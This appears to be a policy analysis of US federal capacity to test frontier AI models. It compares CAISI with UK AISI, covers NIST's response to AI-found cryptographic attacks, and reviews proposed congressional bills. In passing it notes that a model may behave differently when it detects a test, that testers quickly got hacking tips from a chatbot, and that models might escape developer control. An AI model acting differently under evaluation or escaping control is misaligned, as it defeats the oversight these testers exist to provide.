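UK AISI began in the same month as its American counterpart and tests many of the same companies' models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, which appears to cover several years. Transformer's and ABC News's comparisons of the two institutes' yearly funding imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year. The Institute for Progress's larger plan would therefore only raise CAISSI's funding to UK AISI's level. The U.S. government would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of its total budget.

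Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI had completed more evaluations with about a third of the staff, although the two counts may measure different things. UK AISI's advantage is clearer in the depth and speed of its testing. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its testers also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring.

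Higher salaries don't explain the difference, because UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the ordinary American cap. But UK AISI can recruit from more countries. CAISI employs only U.S. citizens, whereas an American, Xander Davies, leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards. The America First Policy Institute says that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, so the citizenship rule excludes a large share of the people with the right experience.

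UK AISI also has better connections than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI while helping to run the institute. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI official at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decisions about Anthropic's models, according to Transformer.

The institute resembles CAISSI more in its political history than in its budget. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it in November 2023, and Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning the July 2024 election. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, a change that DSIT's *Performance report* attributes to the institute's focus on national security. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer, so the institute has worked under three prime ministers. CAISSI also survived a change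 of governing party and the removal of "safety" from its name, but it emerged with little money and no permanent director.

Some of Britain's advantages come from its system of government. When a new party takes power, ministers and their personal advisers change, but the officials who run departments usually stay. A prime minister with a majority in Parliament can also promise an institute several years of money and expect to deliver it. CAISI's funding, by contrast, depends on a yearly decision by Congress, which the president's party may not control.

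Other advantages would be easier to copy. Congress gave the CHIPS program money for five years at once and could do the same for CAISI. A president could make the unit's chief scientist a White House adviser, as Starmer did with Leung, without taking that person away from the laboratory. The unit might also be able to hire foreign researchers for unclassified work.

Most of the leading companies operate under American law, so Congress could require them to provide access, an advantage Britain lacks. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell it how they create and train their models. Britain could do little if they stopped sending models.

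### Testers from other places

CAISSI can leave some of the work to other agencies. The NSA, which already helps with evaluations, is well suited to testing whether a model can break into a protected network, but less obviously suited to testing whether one can help someone grow a dangerous virus. According to Horizon, NSA staff also have other AI work, including a study of how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

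The Energy Department's national laboratories fill part of that gap. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified buildings and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The department's laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings. NSPM-11 directs the department to support new high-security computing and an AI "test range".

But the June order gives the department no role in testing models before release. The Federation of American Scientists notes that laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to speed up science, which is different from studying the models themselves. It proposes a new contractor-run laboratory for Commerce that could pay more than the civil service. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

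The reserve of outside experts that NSPM-11 assigned to the Office of Personnel Management could help with rare specialties, such as a particular family of toxins, but would add less to routine testing. If 40 experts each gave ten days a year, they would supply 80 person-weeks, enough to test about four more models in the hypothetical office. They could give much more, because federal rules let special government employees serve up to 130 days a year while keeping their outside jobs.

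Those jobs would also create conflicts of interest. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies, and Google would reasonably object if an OpenAI engineer examined its unreleased model. A reserve would probably have to draw mainly on universities, nonprofits and retired staff. UK AISI's co-founder, Ian Hogarth, avoided a conflict by selling an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, but this was expensive, and few people volunteering ten days a year would do the same.

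Fellowships and staff loans provide full-time help, but usually only for a year or two. The Institute for Progress treats loans from other agencies and exchanges with universities as stopgaps that could not sustain even its $26 million version of CAISI.

Evaluators inside the companies can see things that government testers cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

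Someone with this access could learn how a company trains a model and uses it internally before release. Outside testers see little of this, and it may matter a good deal if a model becomes dangerous during training. But the companies chose these evaluators and agreed to what they may examine. The evaluators' published terms do not make them advisers to the government, and a nonprofit is unlikely to have the classified knowledge needed for some weapons tests. METR already had a research agreement with CAISI, which might give the government a way to learn from METR's work. Officials would still need their own staff to tell whether METR had missed something.

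### NIST's answer on cryptography

In December 2026 NIST made a fast technical judgment in a field where it has worked for decades. On November 30 Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which included a new attack. Two federal standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, and if the attack had broken them, agencies and companies would have had to replace protections they were still installing. On December 3 NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

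Three days is very fast for a question this difficult, and long experience must be part of the reason. NIST and its predecessor have issued encryption standards since the 1970s. Before publishing ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024, NIST ran an open competition for about eight years in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. Its staff therefore knew the mathematics, the published attacks and the right experts to consult.

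Computers had already checked the proofs, so nobody needed to spend weeks looking for an error. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had also concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the two standards, though it expected the attack to improve. If NIST saw the papers before publication, it had more than three days. NIST was also judging its own standards, which gave it a motive to be reassuring, although the panel's agreement makes this less worrying.

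The question was also unusually clear, since a cryptographer can ask whether a known attack breaks a published standard at a given key size. A CAISI tester judging whether a new model is safe to release has no such standard, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Experience would also help the tester, since someone who had tested every major model since 2024 could quickly recognize an unusual result. But even testers as experienced as NIST's cryptographers would take longer to reach an answer and be less certain of it.

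Experienced reviewers may also not be the first to find a flaw. In July 2026 another Claude model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new federal standard on digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day. But NIST's slow procedure limited the damage, because HAWK was still a candidate and nobody had deployed it.

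## Proposed designs for AI oversight tested against the record

NIST could answer the cryptography question in three days largely because it had kept experts on the same work for decades, which few of the offices in this comparison managed to do.

| Case | Legal basis | Home | Staff | Money | Competence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science advisers, 1957 to 1973 | President's choice, then a reorganization plan | White House | Part-time outside scientists, small full-time staff | White House budget | Most of it left in 1973 | Nixon closed the office |
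| OSTP, since 1976 | Statute | White House | Mostly detailees and fellows | Yearly appropriation, lenders' payrolls | Varies with the president | Has lasted, with long vacancies |
| Year 2000 council, 1998 to 2000 | Executive order | White House | A few managers | Agency budgets, emergency fund | Agencies kept part of it | Closed on schedule |
| Cybersecurity board and coordinator, up to 2018 | Presidents' orders and staffing decisions | White House | Small, partly borrowed | White House budget | Depended on a few people | Bush ended the board, Trump the coordinator's post |
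| National cyber director, since 2021 | Statute | White House | Excepted-service hires, detailees | Yearly appropriation | Lost some AI staff by 2026 | Survived one change of president |
| US Digital Service, since 2014 | No statute | OMB, later elsewhere in the EOP | Terms of up to four years | Appropriations, some agency payments | Lost much of it in 2025 | Survived 2017, new name and purpose in 2025 |
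| 18F, 2014 to 2025 | GSA's decision | GSA | Terms of up to eight years | Client fees | Lost in 2025 | Survived 2017, but not 2025 |
| CHIPS office, since 2022 | Statute for the program | Commerce | Recent hires, many on probation | Five-year appropriation | Lost a third or more of its staff in 2025 | Program continued |
| Computing and nanotechnology research offices | Statute | Under OSTP's council | Partly on loan from agencies | Shares from member agencies | Mostly stayed in the agencies | Have lasted |
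| NTIA, since 1978 | Executive order, then statute | Commerce | Technical staff already at the department | Department budget | Largely kept | Has lasted |
| Space Council and pandemic office | Statute | White House | About 20 at most | White House budget | Left with the staff | Long or repeated dormancy |
| CAISSI and its predecessors, since 2023 | Commerce secretary's discretion | NIST | Recent specialist hires, borrowed experts | $10 million to $15 million a year | Partly kept | Survived 2025 |

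These cases suggest five questions to ask of any new design: whether a president could revoke the office, whether a president could leave its posts empty, whether its experts would stay, whether it could compel anyone to act, and whether it could examine a company's models if the company refused. CAISI is weak on all five.

### The bills before Congress

Lawmakers have proposed several remedies. The table draws on the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Transformer, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the newest bills. The last row comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

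| Proposal | Stage reached | Who would test models | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Introduced February 2026 | A center inside NIST | Nothing new |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House committee markup, June 2026 | The existing unit inside NIST | Nothing new |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | The same unit outside NIST, plus licensed private auditors | Hire a licensed auditor |
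| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Licensed private auditors | Publish and follow a safety framework, and accept audits |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Independent verification organizations | Get approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department | Submit the most powerful models for testing before sale |

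Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The proposals became much tougher during 2026. In February, Senator Maria Cantwell cosponsored S. 3952, which relies on voluntary cooperation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to make AI companies owe the public a duty of care and to let the government block unsafe models. That month, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards that the government, not the companies, would set.

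### Putting the testing unit into law

S. 3952 would require NIST's director to establish the center within 90 days, under the name it had until September. A later commerce secretary could then no longer close the center with a memo, but the bill would do little about the four problems other than revocation.

The center would assess AI systems "using publicly available or voluntarily provided information", and the bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority. The section that creates the center authorizes no money for it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year, roughly enough for the present work. A separate section of S. 3952 would expand the authority to hire critical technical experts, which could help with recruitment.

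A secretary who disliked the center could comply with S. 3952 by keeping a few people there to publish best practices. The Space Council's statute stayed in force for 24 years while the council had no staff. Supporters of the House bill answer that a secure legal position might attract better people. That is plausible, since experts have less reason to learn a job that may disappear. But the unit is losing people now. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, left at about the same time as its director, Chris Fall, according to the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Christiano was one of the specialists who had outlasted several of the unit's leaders.

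One clause of S. 3952 could make the unit less useful. A company that voluntarily provides information may decide which parts are confidential, and only the company and the center may see those parts. Other agencies could receive "aggregated, deidentified information". The TRAINS task force exists to bring in people such as weapons experts at national laboratories. Read literally, the clause would keep those experts from seeing the results that CAISSI most needs help with, unless the company agreed not to treat the results as confidential.

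### Moving it out of NIST

The Great American AI Act draft would place the unit directly in the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the secretary. The unit would receive $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and license private auditors, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The LessWrong essay adds that the draft would let the unit pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale and charge a wider range of fees than the FRONTIER Act allows.

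The money and the pay rules address the loss of experts better than anything in S. 3952. The authorization would also last until September 2029, about eight months into the next presidency, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

The move itself is less certain to help. A director who reports to the secretary has one fewer superior to persuade, and Richard Clarke refused to run the new cybersecurity unit in 2003 because of the layers above it. Licensing auditors is also closer to regulation than anything NIST does, so companies might become warier of NIST's other staff if NIST did the licensing. But the unit would leave behind NIST's laboratories, its reputation for careful measurement, and a research budget that NIST's leaders can partly redirect.

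Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed housing the unit in the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the unit within Commerce. Studying the move first seems right, because most of the science office's staff refused to follow its work to the National Science Foundation in 1973, though a transfer inside Commerce would be more like the telecommunications move of 1978.

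### A regulator that can block a model

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model. The idea predates the alarm of 2026. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the same department.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill came seven weeks after the draft of the Great American AI Act, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and would assign most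 of the remaining work to a new under secretary for AI security.

The bill creates the under secretary position in one line of its definitions. According to the LessWrong essay, it provides no appropriation or hiring authority for the new office and doesn't mention the existing testing unit. The under secretary would still have to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing auditors within 180 days. The national cyber director's office took more than ten months to get both a director and its funding. The under secretary could start sooner, because the secretary makes the appointment without a Senate vote, but would have no staff to draft the rules.

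Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The power to suspend a model would by itself let the government compel developers, but deciding when to use that power requires people who understand the model.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration later cleared a broad launch. A statute would keep the next president from quietly dropping this practice. It could also protect companies if it required officials to publish their criteria and explain any refusal.

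The SAFE AI Act draft would give government evaluators the most access. They would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Their unit, called CAISI in the draft, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The outline from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also proposes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

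Those duties would need far more people than the unit has. Placing four evaluators in each of five companies would take 20 people, close to the unit's whole staff in 2026. A limit on capability growth would be even harder to enforce. In the Year 2000 effort, everyone could use a single definition of compliance to judge whether a system had passed, but there is no agreed measure of how much more capable one AI model is than another.

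Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Federation of American Scientists expects an enlarged testing unit to need about that long to reach full strength, so the delay would be largely wasted unless Congress funded the hiring from the first day.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and injured people could sue even if the regulator had no staff. But lawsuits come after the harm, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the hardest part of such a regime is turning a principle of liability into a workable standard.

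State law is the other backstop. The July FRONTIER text would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. The history of dormant offices supports that worry, because if a federal law displaced state laws and the office responsible for it then went unstaffed, nobody would be in charge. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

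### Why a deadline needs testers

A law can require a company to submit each model and give the government 30 days to test it. The hypothetical office, with the equivalent of ten full-time testers, can do about 43 person-weeks of work in that time. It needs 18 person-weeks for a thorough test, so if four companies each submit a model in the same month, testing them all thoroughly would take 72 person-weeks.

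The law has to specify what happens when the time for testing runs out. If companies may release their models at that point, the office can test two thoroughly and leave two untested, or give each model about 60 percent of a proper test. The requirement would then be weakest in the busiest months, when companies are racing one another. If companies must wait until testing is done, the office needs about seven weeks to finish, and the last model comes out nearly three weeks late. The requirement would formally remain in force, but a delayed company would have a strong reason to ask the White House for an exception. In May 2026, a request from one outside adviser was reportedly enough to stop an executive order hours before its signing.

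With 20 full-time testers, the office would have 86 person-weeks and could finish all four tests on time. The Institute for Security and Technology says more generally that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The clock should start when the office has everything it needs, because if it starts when a company announces a model, the company can use up the testers' time by sending documents late.

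Fees could help, because funding would grow with the number of models that needed testing. But a testing office funded by fees would face the same pressure 18F did to neglect work that no single client asks for, such as developing new tests.

### The trade representative as a model

Some disputes in 2026 were about who was in charge, and a tester at Commerce could not have settled them. Frazier proposes giving the national cyber director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as the law does for the U.S. trade representative in trade policy. The same design could work for AI.

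Congress created the post of trade representative in 1962. The office, part of the Executive Office of the President, has more than 200 employees, most of them career staff. The representative coordinates trade policy across the departments, negotiates with foreign governments, and can impose tariffs on countries that treat American trade unfairly, subject to the president's direction. Other departments pay attention because the representative takes part in making trade deals. An AI office given "primary responsibility" would have much less influence if it did not also have something to decide, such as the terms of the agreements under which companies hand over their models.

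The trade office has kept its place under presidents of both parties. In 2012 Obama proposed merging it with parts of the Commerce Department, but Congress did not agree. The office has unusually strong support in Congress because the Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce. The committees that use this power want a trade official who answers to them, while no committee has a comparable stake in an AI office.

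This design could have prevented the confusion between the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. But a president could still ignore the office, and it would put expert staff in the part of government where earlier offices had the most trouble keeping them. The design makes more sense for a small office that settles disputes than for one that employs the testers.

### Evaluation by the NSA or the national laboratories

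The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories already have permanent experts, staff with security clearances, and secure buildings. A new president would find it much harder to remove their staff than to remove the staff of a White House office. The 2025 dismissals of probationary federal workers did not apply directly to most laboratory scientists, because they work for contractors.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would build on this. The energy secretary would have to start a program within 90 days, with both standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Testing would be mandatory for developers above a set level of computing power. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, according to the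 text on congress.wiki. The program would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, which could include nationalization.

The bill would provide the authority to compel cooperation and gain access, and the laboratories would provide experts. But the laboratories and the NSA want to use the models they would be judging. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the military wants to adopt the best models quickly. Eisenhower's scientists were useful because they could contradict departments that favored their own weapons. An evaluator at the Pentagon or the Energy Department might have to contradict a superior who was waiting to use the model.

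Secrecy makes this harder to correct. Some findings must stay secret because they would help an attacker, but secrecy can also hide a weak test or an unwelcome answer, as it did when the White House withheld Garwin's report on the supersonic transport. Congress could require that committees and cleared GAO auditors see the complete results. GAO, which checked agencies' claims in the Year 2000 effort, could then compare a testing office's findings about a model with what the model did after release.

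### Private auditors and the risk of capture

Licensed auditors would let the government use skills it cannot hire. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, defended the idea in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that "freezing" rules in place won't work for a technology that changes this quickly, and that a competitive market of verifiers could adapt.

The July FRONTIER text is meant to keep auditors in such a market honest. An applicant for a license has to disclose its funding, show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods. An auditor must lose its license if models it verified prove too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Panels of outside experts could advise on licenses, which would give the under secretary something like the panels of Eisenhower's scientists.

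The government would still need its own experts. Before granting a license, the under secretary must find that "every element" of the applicant's plan is adequate, and an office without engineers would have to rely on the applicant's claims. The full assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Auditors would therefore have few clients, and one that lost a client might lose a large part of its income. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent.

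Government evaluators can be captured too. Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Someone who spends two years in a company's offices will learn a great deal about its models, but may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies and requiring a waiting period before they join a company they examined would each reduce this risk. Banning everyone who had ever worked in the industry would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests.

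Companies can also influence the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Lawmakers need information that companies have, so the practical safeguard is to give Congress advisers who can check what companies tell it.

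### Which tasks belong in the statute

Freedman's worry about frozen rules also applies to public testers. S. 3952 lists 17 functions for the center, including tools for detecting AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need training. None of the 17 deals with a model escaping its developer's control, a risk that by the autumn was one of the main reasons lawmakers gave for acting. A unit of 20 to 30 people could not perform all 17 well, and an unsympathetic director could choose the easiest ones.

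The July FRONTIER text covers new kinds of danger better, because it defines catastrophic risk mainly by results, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and has the under secretary review the rules for safety frameworks every year. It covers smaller models worse. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it, even though the text requires the under secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which will often make smaller training runs more dangerous.

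A statute can safely specify the harms an office must look for, the office's right to examine models, and its duty to report. Test methods belong in rules that the office can change. Telecommunications law worked roughly this way, since the duty to assign government frequencies outlasted several generations of radio equipment.

### Insulation and accountability

Every protection for a testing office also makes it less accountable to voters. If the office can block a model that millions of people want to use, the public needs someone to hold responsible when the office is wrong. An office with secure funding and permanent staff might also be slow to drop a bad test or act on its own views about how fast AI should advance.

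Congress could give the director a fixed term and limit the president's power to remove them, but this protection may be weaker than it looks. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Presidents have also bypassed officials they distrusted without removing them.

A more promising design would protect the measurements and leave the decision to politicians. Career specialists would run the tests and put their findings on record. A commerce secretary who answers to the president would decide whether to block a model and would have to give written reasons. The secretary could overrule the testers but could not rewrite their results. Lewis cites research on state revenue forecasts that supports this kind of mixture.

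The division is imperfect because choosing what to test for is partly political, as Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" showed. Congress could reduce the problem by listing a few dangers the office must always test for and letting the director add others.

Some would avoid the whole difficulty by using a temporary task force, which can start in days and cannot become a permanent bureaucracy. The Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, about three months after Trump announced the force, to hire external safety auditors, while the SAFE draft would take 18 months to introduce most of its measures. A task force may be the best choice for a finite job, such as helping hospitals fix the flaws that Mythos can find. But testing new models has no end date, and each test is more useful when the same people can compare it with earlier ones. A task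 force would have to leave that work to a permanent office or start again at the next alarm.

### The combination that the evidence favors

The record supports a testing unit that stays in the Commerce Department, is authorized by statute, and has multiyear funding and a core of permanent specialists who don't all leave in the same year. Companies would have to give the unit access to their models. The commerce secretary would decide how to act on its findings, and a small White House office would settle disputes between departments. Private auditors and the national laboratories would provide skills the unit lacks.

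The evidence is strongest that a statute alone does not keep an office staffed, since the Space Council, the pandemic office and the National AI Initiative Office all lost their staff while keeping their legal basis. The case for planning around the end dates of staff loans and term appointments is nearly as strong, because people leave on those dates even when nobody wants them to.

The preference for a department over the White House has moderate support, but that support rests heavily on NTIA, and 18F is a clear counterexample. NTIA also had a daily task that other agencies depended on. Congress could give CAISSI a similar task by requiring agencies to obtain its assessment before they buy a frontier model for sensitive work, though none of the earlier cases tested a rule quite like that. Multi-year funding has weaker support, because it kept the CHIPS program running but did not protect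 its employees.

Of the proposed designs, compulsory access has the least precedent. No earlier office in the comparison had a lasting power to examine a private company's technology. Companies gave the Year 2000 council their figures voluntarily, and Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers lasted less than 15 months. The case for compulsion therefore rests mainly on how easily a company could now withdraw from its agreement with CAISI.
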